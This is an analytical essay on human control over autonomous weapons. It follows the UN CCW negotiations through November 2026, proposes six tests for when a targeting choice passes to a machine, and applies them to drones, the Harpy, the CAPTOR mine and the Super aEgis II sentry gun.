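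Most of these measures are only things that states "should" do, but the draft prohibits outright the use of weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. States should also ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy or disable itself. The "and/or" weakens human control, because a mine that reliably disables itself on a timer would meet the standard even if nobody could deactivate it.

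States should also restrict the weapons to "military objects". If this rules out targeting soldiers, it comes close to the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people. But the stated reason for the restriction is to protect civilians, and it too is only a recommendation.

The limits in the draft follow from the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", and even that was controversial. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the United States said in 2025 that this was a new term and not a requirement of humanitarian law. It wanted the group to spell out existing rules and practical ways of applying them.

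### The text of September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the report "significantly watered down". Russia, the United States and others had insisted on changes, and the final version no longer mentions ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and restricts weapons that cannot comply.

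The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the report a week later at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties. He said it specifies how people exercise control and judgement and sets out measures to reduce risk. Neither he nor Human Rights Watch mentioned a maximum number of hours or square kilometres.

Now that the reference to predictability is gone, states that want strict limits on duration will find it harder to argue that the agreed text already implies them. They can still rely on humanitarian law, but it leaves the commander to decide what duration is too long.

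On the last day of the session, the chair clarified what counts as a "group of targets" that people have chosen for a weapon, which the June draft had left vague. According to a United Nations transcript, he explained that personnel must have determined the group themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. If they give the weapon only a class of targets and it picks out the members, the text still covers the weapon. His explanation supports the boundary that Sari wanted, but it describes how the delegates understood the text and is not part of the text.

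Turkey interpreted the text differently at the same meeting. Its delegate said that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control over a weapon at every phase of its use. Turkey also understands the text to allow autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person authorised beforehand. On that reading, the decision to activate a weapon can be the only human control over it, provided that humanitarian law permits the attack.

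### The conference of November 2026

A large majority of states wanted to go further. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, 15 abstained, and Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee. The ICRC described this second resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument, in a statement quoted by A News.

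Such votes show what governments favour but do not create a treaty. The CCW's members decide by consensus, so a single member can block a proposal that all the others support. By September, 70 of the 128 members supported negotiations on a binding instrument.

Their Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the conference start negotiations. The ICRC wanted binding rules within a year.

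*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was cut back. By Thursday evening, delegates had put its main terms in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday they considered a "framework protocol", although nobody seemed sure what that was. At about two on Saturday morning, the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

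Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and he blames Russia for both changes. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, confirmed part of this account. He said some delegations, which he did not name, had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

The conference closed on 21 November with a two-year mandate for a group of governmental experts to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. The group could recommend a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate one immediately. The wording that delegates dropped at half past three would have committed the experts to including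 restrictions, a category that covers limits on time and area.

Supporters of a treaty argued that states need common rules before the weapons spread. At the September meeting, Austria said that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law, and that another round of discussion would not settle the remaining disputes. Russia told the same meeting that existing law applies in full and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. It accepted that people must control these weapons but wanted each state to choose how. It also argued that the weapons could reduce the harm of war.

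Among the other opponents, Turkey did not want the group's work to lead to a binding treaty. The United States would not commit to one, although diplomats said that its delegates, unlike Russia's, had looked for a compromise. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* relays this account in Romanian from the Guardian. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) also lists Israel among the opponents.

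The positions of some European states are less clear. Antena 3 lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. But it also reports that European and NATO states, as well as China and Iran, supported a new protocol or were open to one. Both may be true, because a government could be open to a protocol and still prefer a non-binding agreement.

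Humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons, as Russia says. It also applied to landmines in 1996, when states nevertheless adopted a protocol requiring scattered mines to destroy themselves within 30 days. Russia and the United States are both parties to it. They could argue that a numerical limit suits a mine better than a weapon that can tell a tank from a car, but they can't consistently say that general rules always make specific limits unnecessary.

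Løvold thinks states serious about a treaty will now have to pursue it outside the CCW, where Russia has no veto. States banned anti-personnel mines this way in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Neither Russia nor the United States joined either treaty, so a similar one on autonomous weapons might limit how long a Belgian munition could search while a Russian one could still search for days. Finland accepted that kind of inequality when it joined the mine ban in 2012, but it left the treaty 14 years later.

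## Tests for when the decision has passed to the machine

Suppose a scout reports a single enemy tank in an otherwise empty valley, and a commander immediately activates a loitering munition to search the valley. If the munition strikes within a minute, it will almost certainly hit that tank, so she has in effect chosen its target. If it strikes a week later, it may hit any vehicle that has driven in since, so she has chosen only a kind of vehicle. But no single minute turns her choice into the machine's. Even if the chance of hitting something other than the tank rises from almost nothing to near certainty over the week, it rises by only about 0.01 percentage points a minute on average. The same applies to area, since nobody would say that widening the search by one metre took the decision out of her hands.

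A week's delay can differ from a minute's even if no single extra minute matters, just as people can tell babies from adults without being able to name the minute when childhood ends. If a week were no different from a minute because each extra minute makes no difference, then a baby would be an adult, because nobody grows up in a minute. Philosophers disagree about exactly where such arguments go wrong, but hardly anyone accepts their conclusions.

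Governments often set an exact limit where there is no natural one. One extra milligram of alcohol does not turn a safe driver into a dangerous one, but the police need a number. Alcohol limits are comparatively easy to set because there is only one quantity to measure. The commander's control over the decision depends on how long the munition searches, how large an area it covers, how many vehicles could match its profile, how good her information is and whether she can recall the munition. One munition may search for longer than another but over a smaller area, so there is no single scale on which to mark the point where the decision passes to the machine.

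Some of the experts whose views the ICRC reported in 2018 wanted states to agree on a minimum level of human control instead of looking for the exact point at which the decision passes to the machine. This is practical because states could require enough control to keep people well clear of the doubtful cases, just as airlines make their aircraft carry reserve fuel without working out the exact litre at which a flight becomes dangerous. But states would also forbid some attacks in which a person would have kept the decision.

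States would still have to say what counts as control and how much is enough. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, point out that the phrase "meaningful human control" lets diplomats avoid arguing about the difference between automatic and autonomous weapons, but that someone still has to define it. The ICRC wants a "sufficiently direct and close connection" between the user's intent and the consequences of the attack, and admits that questions remain about how close. That wording is no more precise than "so far removed", but at least six tests in the debate could sharpen it.

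### A fixed cap on time and area

States have already limited some mines to an hour of activity and others to 30 days. A similar cap on how long an autonomous weapon may search, and over how large an area, would be a direct test of distance in time and space. Engineers could build the cap into the weapon, and investigators could compare it with the weapon's log. The limit would not depend on the judgment of a commander who might be tired or too optimistic.

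It is less obvious when to start measuring the time. Suppose a missile flies for half an hour with its sensor off and then searches for five minutes. Article 36 focuses on the period in which a weapon compares sensor readings with a target profile, which here is five minutes. But by the end of the search, the user's information is at least 35 minutes old. Article 36 therefore suggests a separate rule that the search must come soon enough after a person's legal judgement for that judgement still to be relevant.

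Article 36 calls numerical limits on the number and power of a weapon's strikes "perhaps inevitably arbitrary" and for now prefers general principles. An arbitrary limit can still be useful, as the alcohol limit for drivers is. A more serious problem is that no single limit suits every place. A cap of one hour and ten square kilometres would permit a ten-minute search of a crowded market but forbid a two-day search for a radar in a desert where nothing else resembles it, even though the user would know what the weapon would strike in the desert.

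States could set different caps for deserts and towns, as they set different speed limits for motorways and streets. But to set each cap, they would need to know what it was meant to protect.

### Whether a person decided on this attack

The ICRC worries that a user who gives a general instruction is not applying her intent to each specific attack. One possible test is therefore whether a person decided on the specific attack, no matter how long beforehand. The result depends on what counts as a single attack.

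Article 36 argues that if the law requires a human judgement about each attack, an attack must have limits in time, space and purpose, because otherwise one judgement could cover a whole campaign. A weapon should not go from one attack to the next without a new human decision, and users should not merge several distinct military objectives into one. On this reading, ten tanks on one hillside might be the object of a single attack, but all the tanks in a province could not be. The user must have had a definite situation in mind, though she need not have picked out an individual tank.

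The answer also depends on when an attack begins. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives a reason for dating it from the weapon's activation. From then on, anything in the area that matches the target profile is in direct danger, even if the weapon has not detected it yet. The idea comes from a 1982 survey in which military lawyers discussed mines. If an attack begins at activation, the user has always decided on it, unless there is also a limit on how much one attack can include. Others think the attack begins only when the weapon detects or selects a target, which would mean that the user never decides on it.

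This test closely follows the moral claim that killing a person requires a human decision about that killing. It also explains why people worry more about a weapon that moves from town to town than about one that guards a single bridge. But the test is too easy to pass. The officer who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender decided on each strike separately, yet left the choice of target to the computer.

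### Whether what the user knew still holds

In March 2019 the ICRC told states, in a statement quoted by Article 36, that combatants' legal assessments must be "reasonably proximate in time" to the attack. If an assessment is part of a plan, its assumptions must remain valid until the attack. Boulanin and colleagues consider this fundamental to whether an attack is lawful. They give the example of a house that stops being a military objective when the enemy soldiers using it leave.

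A user can apply this test in advance by listing her assumptions and estimating how long each will last. The commander whose munition hit the ambulance assumed that the two armies would still be at war, that civilians would stay out of the valley and that hardly any ambulances would be there. The war would probably go on for weeks and the civilians would stay away for days, but the ambulances would come soon after the battle. The assumption that fails soonest limits how long the munition should search, so this search should have ended by about eight in the morning. The limit might be a few seconds in a busy street and months in the deep sea.

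A user can also make her assumptions last longer by controlling the weapon's surroundings. Boulanin and colleagues describe this as one of three kinds of control, along with control over the weapon's settings and control through supervision. If soldiers fence off a road and turn back civilian traffic, the assumption that only military vehicles use the road will hold for as long as the soldiers stay.

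A user who activates a weapon cannot know that nothing will change afterwards. If nothing does, she may only have been lucky, like the commander who last checked a field at noon. A fairer test is whether she had good reason to expect her assumptions to hold.

Even if the human's assumptions still hold, the weapon may have determined whom to kill. The officer who laid the CAPTOR mines had made assumptions that were all still true when one of the mines sank a submarine, but she had not chosen which submarine. The test shows whether she is likely to have made a mistake, not whether she chose the target.

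### Whether someone could stop the strike

One test is what people can still do just before the strike. If a supervisor can stop the munition when it finds the ambulance, it matters less that the commander's information is 20 hours old. Whether the supervisor can do so depends on the communications link, what the supervisor can see, the time available and whether the weapon responds to a command to stop. Emily Defina, a legal adviser at the ICRC, suggests in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* that armed forces may have to design and use autonomous systems at human speed so that people can step in.

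The officers who fired a cruise missile at a bridge would fail this test if they could not recall the missile, even though they chose the bridge themselves. Someone can also pass the test for each individual strike and still not be in control. Suppose one supervisor watches 50 munitions, and each alerts her once every ten minutes. She receives five alerts a minute, which leaves 12 seconds for each, so she could stop any one of the strikes but couldn't judge them all properly.

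A program could also be used to stop strikes, for example by calling off an attack when it detects a red cross. Article 36 is wary of such programs. The law requires attackers to presume that people and objects are civilian unless there is evidence otherwise, but the program would protect only those it recognised, so civilians would have to make themselves recognisable. Commanders might also launch attacks they would otherwise have refused, because they trusted the program to call them off if necessary. Article 36 therefore suggests that users should not rely on such a feature when they estimate civilian harm.

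It expresses less concern about a ship's gun that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire, provided the crew do not treat this as a reason to leave the gun running. Both programs might save lives, but a weapon that stops itself does not give a person the chance to decide.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives a philosophical account of control that does not require anyone to be close by. It starts from a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza about when people are responsible for their actions. On this theory, whatever leads a person to act must be able to respond to reasons, and it must be her own. A woman with a severe fear of open spaces may see an injured man in the street and know that she ought to help him, but be unable to go out because her fear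 doesn't respond to that reason. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons but fail the second condition, because the reasons are somebody else's.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon and the people around it as a single mechanism through which people act. They set two conditions for human control, which they call tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, however many devices stand between the person and the effect. It must also respond when the facts change. If a target turned out to be a group of children, that would be a reason not to attack, and the system would have to behave differently. The idea comes from Nozick's test of knowledge, which Devitt also used.

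A program can give the right answers while relying on the wrong feature. One that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies relied on snow, because most of the wolves stood in it. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, the munition in the valley tracked engine heat, while the commander's reason for attacking was a threat to her troops. At dawn a hot engine there indicated such a threat, but by the afternoon it no longer did.

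Tracing means that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may justly blame her for those effects. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving. The driver may be unable to control his car when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to when he started drinking, knowing he would drive home.

Sometimes several people each have part of this understanding, but nobody has all of it. In one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's examples, the programmers know the weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business. The commanders accept responsibility for using it but overestimate what it can do. The weapon is outside human control even though nobody means any harm.

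These conditions explain why someone beside a weapon may not control it, while someone far away may. They also apply to the whole arrangement around the weapon. If the commander had set her munition to stop at eight, its sensors would have been no better, but the arrangement would have tracked her reason much better. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly argue that engineers can keep a self-driving car under control, even if it copes badly with cyclists, by giving it a separate lane.

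The tracing condition is hard to meet in practice. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, lists what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon, including its accuracy and explosive power, whether it can comply with the law in that place, how much supervision it needs, whether staff could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could take it over and how well its operators have been trained. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders will manage all this just because official procedures require it. The group Article 36 complained in *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’*, a briefing on the UN draft, that the draft contained no clear requirement for users to understand the weapon and its likely effects.

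A commander may use a weapon that she knows can't comply with the law in order to gain an advantage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that this attack meets both of their conditions for human control, because the weapon does what she wants and she is to blame for it. An attack can therefore be under human control and still be wrong. Counting this attack as controlled is the correct result for the ICRC's question, since the commander, not the machine, decided to break the law.

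The mine in the deep sea is a better counterexample. It tracks the navy's reasons for sinking submarines, and an officer understands it and accepts responsibility, but its sonar still determines which crew drowns. The test is also weak because the relevant reasons may be those of designers, lawmakers or others rather than the commander's, so a government could defend almost any weapon by finding somebody whose reasons the weapon had tracked.

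### Whether the target is a person

The ICRC thought the type of target was perhaps the most important factor in the ethics of an autonomous weapon. Its concerns about agency, dignity and responsibility are most acute when a weapon picks out people directly. Article 36 wants a ban on target profiles that represent people, because a weapon that uses one attacks a person merely as the source of certain sensor data, and says the ban would have "a compelling simplicity". Engineers can usually tell from the profile whether a weapon will pick out people, without knowing who will use it or for how long.

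The line is not perfectly sharp. It may take 150 kilograms to set off an anti-vehicle mine and only 10 kilograms to set off an anti-personnel mine, but states have argued about anti-vehicle mines with fuses so sensitive that a person might set them off.

Article 36 objects to weapons that search for people, but not to every weapon that kills them. A torpedo mine that drowns a hundred sailors passes this test because its target profile describes a submarine, while a gun that searches for and shoots one sentry fails. A weapon that hunts unmanned aircraft may leave the choice of target entirely to a machine without killing anyone. Whether the target is a person affects how much it matters that a machine chose it, but doesn't determine whether a machine made the choice.

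### Where control belongs

People who agree that humans must stay in control may still disagree about when they have to exercise it. Grounded Curiosity presents Defina's argument that they must do so when the weapon is used. She argues that the law requires judgements about the circumstances of a particular attack, so what people did in earlier phases cannot replace control by the user. For example, an engineer who writes a munition's target profile cannot know that ambulances will be driving through the target area on the afternoon of an attack.

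Boulanin and colleagues add that some of these judgements are not calculations. To apply the rule of proportionality, someone has to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage, and there is no fixed ratio between the two that an engineer could program in advance.

But "the point of use" could mean the activation or the strike. The commander, as the munition's user, made her judgement when she activated it, 20 hours before it struck. Those who want control at the point of use need to either limit the search as well or agree with Asaro that a person must decide on each attack close to the time it takes place. Asaro's requirement would rule out most autonomous weapons.

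Others think people exercise control through everything they do before the strike. In 2015 two councils that advise the Dutch government located human control in a "wider loop", a phrase Heyns had used two years earlier. Australia described a "system of control" to the UN expert group in 2019. Mark Roorda makes a similar argument, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss. He argues that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures will use an autonomous weapon only where it will behave as they intend, and that they are plainly to blame if they use it elsewhere. He concludes that a person is in control in both cases, even if nobody is involved when the weapon attacks.

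The American approach is similar. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, distinguish direct control, such as an operator's power to override a weapon, from indirect control, which comes from good grounds for trusting how the weapon will perform. They find that the Pentagon's directive concentrates on the design stage, requiring rigorous checks of hardware and software and realistic trials. The directive also has a rule for a weapon that can't carry out the attack as intended, and they count this rule as a form of direct control.

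The strongest argument for this approach is that the last person in the process often can't correct others' mistakes. No operator can make a heat sensor detect a red cross. Testers with a year to examine the Patriot's software had a much better chance of finding out what it might mistake for a missile than a crew with ten seconds. An army that neglected design and testing and relied on a tired officer's final check would probably kill more people by mistake.

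But if earlier decisions were always enough, no decision could pass to a machine. People design, test and lay landmines, but none of them decides that a mine will kill the particular child who steps on it. Roorda could reply that a commander who followed the procedures would not lay a mine where children walk. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with him that control does not have to be close in space and time, but they think he is wrong to assume that current procedures will keep any future weapon under control.

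People can exercise control early if they already know the relevant facts and those facts will still hold at the time of the attack. Staff who have located the only radar in a desert can choose the target days in advance, but nobody could do that for a valley where the vehicles would change within hours. Experts at a 2019 workshop in Stockholm disagreed about whether better technology could reduce the need for human control, but according to Boulanin and colleagues, both camps accepted that users need at least some control over the weapon's settings, surroundings and operation.

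### Questions in order

Of the six tests, only the cap measures distance. A long or wide search is only a sign that the user may not have chosen the target or may be mistaken about it, and the search for the lone radar shows that this sign can be misleading. Whether a supervisor can stop a strike depends on how long she has after the alert, and a good link can make up for thousands of kilometres. Tracking, tracing and whether the target is a person do not depend on distance.

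Since the tests measure different things, users need not choose between them. A commander, or a lawyer advising her, could ask these questions in order:

1. Has a person picked out the particular target, or is there only one thing in the search area that the weapon could strike? If so, a person has chosen it, however far away it is. If not, the weapon will settle which of several things it strikes.
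2. If the weapon settles this, will somebody check its choice before the strike, with enough time and information to judge it and the power to stop it? If so, that person makes the last human decision. If not, the choice has passed to the machine.
3. Does the user have good reason to think that her grounds for attacking will apply to anything the weapon may strike, for as long as it searches?
4. Does she understand the weapon well enough to answer, and does she know that others will hold her responsible?
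5. Does the weapon look for people?
6. Is the search within any fixed cap on time and area?

Whether a machine has settled the choice depends on who picked out the target and who will check it. The remaining questions concern whether the attack is acceptable. Sari could agree that the munition had settled which tank to destroy and still consider the attack lawful. Someone who thinks a person must choose every target would reject it without asking anything else. The user's grounds matter even when a person has picked out the target, because a bus may have driven onto the bridge since then.

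The cap comes last because a commander who began with it might stop there. The commander in the valley could have kept within a 24-hour cap without ever thinking about ambulances. But a cap is a useful check on her other answers, since she may badly misjudge how long her information will stay accurate.

Some answers will be unclear, because there is no exact minute at which a lone tank stops being the only likely target, but the commander doesn't need to find one. If she is confident that no other vehicle could reach the valley within ten minutes, she can set the munition to search for ten minutes without knowing whether 40 would have been too many. If ten minutes is too short to find the tank, she can keep a link to the munition and check what it finds, or send a lieutenant instead.

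## The tests applied to five weapons

The answers to these six questions depend on how a weapon works and how its user sets it, so they can differ between two modes of the same weapon. A drone whose pilot chooses the target herself looks like the easiest case.

### A drone that finishes the attack

Ukrainian units attack vehicles with small explosive drones that a pilot steers by video. As the drone dives, hills or enemy jamming may cut the radio link, and the pilot loses the picture and the controls just before impact. Some drones therefore carry a program that can finish the attack. The pilot marks a vehicle on her screen, and the program uses the drone's camera to steer towards it.

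Drone models differ in speed and in how far from the target the program can take over. If the pilot marks a lorry from 500 metres away and the drone flies at 20 metres per second, it strikes 25 seconds later. Marking the lorry is the last human decision, and it settles which lorry the drone should hit. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) calls it debatable whether guided munitions are autonomous weapons, because people assign the targets in advance and the munitions only travel to them, track them and strike.

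The answer to the first question is therefore yes, provided the drone hits the lorry she marked. Smoke may hide the lorry for a moment, or another may overtake it, and the program may then follow the wrong vehicle. This is more likely if the pilot marks her target from far away. Suppose the camera's picture is 640 pixels wide and covers 90 degrees. From 500 metres, a lorry seven metres long fills fewer than five pixels, and a second lorry ten metres along the road is only about six pixels from the first. From 100 metres, the lorry fills 22 pixels and the second one is 32 pixels away.

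A pilot who marks a target early to avoid the jamming thus gives the program fewer pixels to follow. She also knows less about what she has marked, since nobody can make out a red cross in five pixels. A zoom lens or a second drone watching from above would help.

If the program drifts to the wrong lorry, the weapon has missed the target the pilot chose, much as a bullet may hit the man next to its target. A deliberate substitution, which engineers have written into the program, is different. When it loses the marked lorry, the program could fly on to where the lorry was last visible, break off the attack, or pick the nearest vehicle that looks similar. Under the third rule, a pilot who marks one lorry in a column of six has also authorised an attack on any of the other five, and the program selects which one. The verdict on this drone can therefore depend on a rule that the pilot may never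 have read.

If the link held, the answer to the second question would also be yes, because she could watch the dive and steer away. Without the link, she couldn't save a child who ran up to the lorry in the last 20 seconds. The officers who fired a cruise missile at a bridge were likewise unable to intervene for two hours.

### A munition that hunts radars

The Harpy's manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), advertises it as "fully autonomous" and claims that forces can launch it without prior intelligence on the target's location. In its brochure *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025), IAI also calls it "fire and forget", the term SIPRI uses for munitions that nobody can redirect in flight.

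Watts and Bode's *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (2023) gives the Harpy a range of 200 kilometres and an endurance of nine hours, both taken from IAI's website. Palladyne AI's page *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* also lists missions of up to nine hours, but the company markets the weapon, so this is hardly independent confirmation. If the endurance figure is right, up to nine hours can pass between the launch, which is the last human decision, and the strike.

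The Harpy searches only part of the more than 125,000 square kilometres within a 200-kilometre radius. According to the World Economic Forum's *Autonomous weapons are already here* (2017), a summary of SIPRI's study, people decide in advance how long a loitering weapon searches, where, and for what category of target.

If the user of a Harpy knows that only one radar in the search area can match its target criteria, she has chosen the target. IAI says she can also launch it without knowing where the radars are. In that case the weapon selects which radar to destroy and nobody checks the selection before it dives, so the choice has passed to the machine.

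Her grounds for attacking may still be good, because an enemy air-defence radar is a military target wherever it stands. But Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's weapons unit, told AFP in November 2026 that such a munition might hit a radar on infrastructure that civilians also use (interview relayed in Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*). The signal identifies the type of radar but not whether there are people in the building underneath. A user could answer the third question confidently for a stretch of desert, but much less confidently for a city with an airport.

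The enemy can also affect which radar the weapon hits, because crews who fear an attack turn their radars off. Watts and Bode cite media reports that Taiwan's Chien Hsiang, which resembles the Harpy, can then break off its dive and go back to circling. If two crews have turned their radars off, the weapon may attack whichever radar comes back on first, and neither its user nor its programmers chose between them. The Harpy NG, a newer model of the Harpy, can attack a secondary target if it does not find the first, or ditch in an area set aside for that. A user who named both targets chose them both, but did not choose which one the weapon would strike.

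The tests would give a different result for a Harpy with a data link and a camera. Watts and Bode record that engineers developed a data link for the Harpy so that operators could designate targets remotely. IAI's smaller Mini Harpy has a camera as well as a radar seeker. IAI gives it a range of 100 kilometres and an endurance of at least 80 minutes, and says that it can abort an attack and try again. In Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition*, the company claims that operators can stop an attack at any stage. An operator who studied the picture could make the last human decision seconds before the strike. But IAI also offers a fully autonomous mode, for which the tests give the same results as for the Harpy.

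Most loitering munitions on the market are closer to the Mini Harpy with its operator. According to *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, the report that accompanies the catalogue, makers generally advertise weapons with operators who must authorise each strike, and who watch the munition over a two-way link and can call off its attack. Watts and Bode caution that they do not know how armed forces operate these weapons, or whether those forces have fielded every advertised feature.

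### A mine that releases a torpedo

CAPTOR is no longer in service. *U.S. Naval Mines and Mining* (National Academies Press) reported that most of the stock was already being phased out, and the U.S. Navy's *US Navy Mines* (2025) does not list it among the mines in use. But the Navy is developing a similar weapon, Hammerhead, for intermediate and deep water.

At a meeting described in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), an expert explained that nobody can communicate with mines such as CAPTOR once a crew has laid them. Some shut down after a set number of weeks, and others stay active for as long as the battery lasts. Laying the mine is therefore the last human decision, and it may come weeks or months before the strike. That decision determines where the mine waits and what kind of vessel it attacks, but the mine selects the individual vessel and nobody can check the selection.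 The answer to both of the first two questions is therefore no.

The place of an attack is limited much more tightly than its time, though it can be kilometres from the mooring. According to the VP-4 Association's *Mk 60 CAPTOR Mine*, a page by a naval veterans' group, the torpedo could run 8,000 yards (7.3 kilometres) at 28 knots or more. It could therefore reach a submarine within a circle of at most about 168 square kilometres, and the longest run would take about eight and a half minutes. The sonar's range may have been shorter than the torpedo's.

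The officer's grounds hold as long as the war continues and no other matching submarine comes near. The VP-4 Association reports that the mine did not respond to the sound signatures of friendly submarines. Neutral submarines are harder to distinguish because countries sell submarines to one another, and a neutral navy's boat may sound much like an enemy boat of the same class.

Sources also differ on how empty the water was. The VP-4 Association describes CAPTOR as a deep-water mine, but the American committee gave its depth as 150 to 600 feet, where research and industrial craft may well be working. One participant in the ICRC's meeting thought the sea was less cluttered than the land. Another replied that this was becoming less true because civilian underwater vehicles were becoming more common.

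The committee also discussed controlling minefields through an acoustic link. An officer could use an on-off signal to disarm the mines when a ceasefire began, so her reasons for using them would no longer have to hold for months. She still would not choose which submarine the armed mines sank. For her to choose, each mine would have to report every contact and wait for her approval, which would give the submarine time to leave.

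### A gun that waits for approval

South Korea's Super aEgis II is a gun turret that uses cameras and heat sensors to find people. SIPRI reports that it can supposedly detect and lock on to a human-sized target 3 kilometres away by day and 2.2 kilometres away at night. If nothing blocked its view, it would cover about 28 square kilometres by day. It recognises people mainly by their heat and movement, so it can't tell a soldier from a farmer.

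The manufacturer, DODAAM, first designed the gun to carry out the whole attack by itself. Prospective buyers worried about mistakes, so the company added safeguards and now offers three modes. In the first, an operator has to enter a password and then fire manually. In the second, the gun fires by itself but a supervisor can override it, and in the third it fires without supervision. Before 2017, DODAAM told a journalist that all its customers had chosen the first mode, but a customer could have changed the setting since.

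In the first mode, the last human decision is to fire at a particular person, and the shot follows at once. The gun only selects whom to bring to the operator's attention. An alert may lead her to think that the person is hostile, even though the gun has detected only something warm that moves. But she can learn more before she decides. Operators of two similar guns, South Korea's SGR-A1 and Israel's Sentry Tech, can use a camera and a loudspeaker to warn the person and see how he reacts. An operator who does this has far better grounds for her decision than an officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that a target is male.

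Nearly every answer changes with the gun's mode. The ICRC warned in 2016 that guns which already select targets might need only new software to attack without approval. In the third mode, the last human decision is to switch the gun on, perhaps the night before, and the gun then selects its targets and fires. SIPRI reports disagreement about whether this could be lawful. Some argue that a weapon which cannot recognise civilians must never fire by itself. Others would allow it where no civilian could reasonably be expected, such as the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. However, the armistice bans weapons in that zone, and neither South Korean gun has ever been deployed there.

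### A drone sent to search without a link

The most worrying case, and the hardest to document, is a drone that someone sends to search an area for vehicles or people and attack what it finds with no live link to anyone. A News reported in November 2026 that armed forces were building more autonomy into their weapons, but that public information did not always establish how much people were involved in individual attacks. Gisel told AFP the same month that the ICRC was concerned about target-seeking offensive weapons on today's battlefields. Neither account identifies a particular strike by such a drone.

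Bächle and Bareis (2025), in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, regard fully autonomous weapons as largely a conceptual possibility, but they mean weapons completely beyond human control. They could be right even if there are drones in use that attack lorries nobody picked out, because a person still chooses the area, the hour and the target profile.

*Increasing autonomy in weapons systems*, by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, reports that UN investigators described Turkish Kargu drones in Libya as programmed to attack targets autonomously, with no need for contact with a soldier. But in PAX's *Slippery Slope* (2021), the manufacturer, STM, claims that the Kargu can "fire-and-forget" once someone enters the target's coordinates. If soldiers in Libya entered the coordinates of a lorry they had seen, they chose the target, and the lack of further contact matters no more than it does for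 an artillery shell. If they entered the corners of a search area, the drone may have chosen. PAX campaigns against these weapons, but even by its account the investigators described how people had programmed the drones, which does not establish who or what selected any particular victim.

Film of a strike seldom shows whether a person or the drone picked the target. A picture sent back from the drone's own camera shows that it had at least a one-way link at the time, and a drone that attacks with no link normally destroys its own recording. Film from a second drone shows the explosion but not the choice of target. Investigators would need the mission settings, the log of the radio link and the software that was running, but the army that launched the drone has reason to keep all of these secret.

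The verdict depends on the circumstances. Suppose a user sends a drone to search ten square kilometres of farmland for an hour and attack any lorry. The launch is the last human decision, and it fixes the kind of target, the place and the time. The drone then selects which lorry to attack and nobody checks its selection, so that choice has passed to the machine. Unless civilians have left the area, the user has little reason to think that every lorry is hostile. If engineers trained the program on pictures, the user also may not know which features it relies on.

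If she had a picture and a minute to refuse, the last decision would be hers again. Evacuating the farmland would give her much better grounds for attacking, but it would not return that decision to her.

### Where the answers conflict

No treaty limits how long or over how large an area these weapons may search, so the table uses example limits of one hour and ten square kilometres for the sixth question.

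| | Marked-target drone | Harpy | CAPTOR | Sentry gun, approval mode | Area-search drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last human decision | Marking the lorry | Launch | Laying the mine | Firing | Launch |
| What the person settled | Which lorry | Types of radar, area, time | Type of submarine, place | Which person | Type of target, area, time |
| What the machine settled | Steering, and any substitute | Which radar | Which submarine | Whom to report | Which lorry |
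| Longest time gap | 25 seconds (example) | 9 hours (maker's claim) | Weeks or months | Almost none | 1 hour (example) |
| Range or area | 500 m (example) | 200 km range (maker's claim) | 168 km² at most | 3 km by day (reported) | 10 km² (example) |
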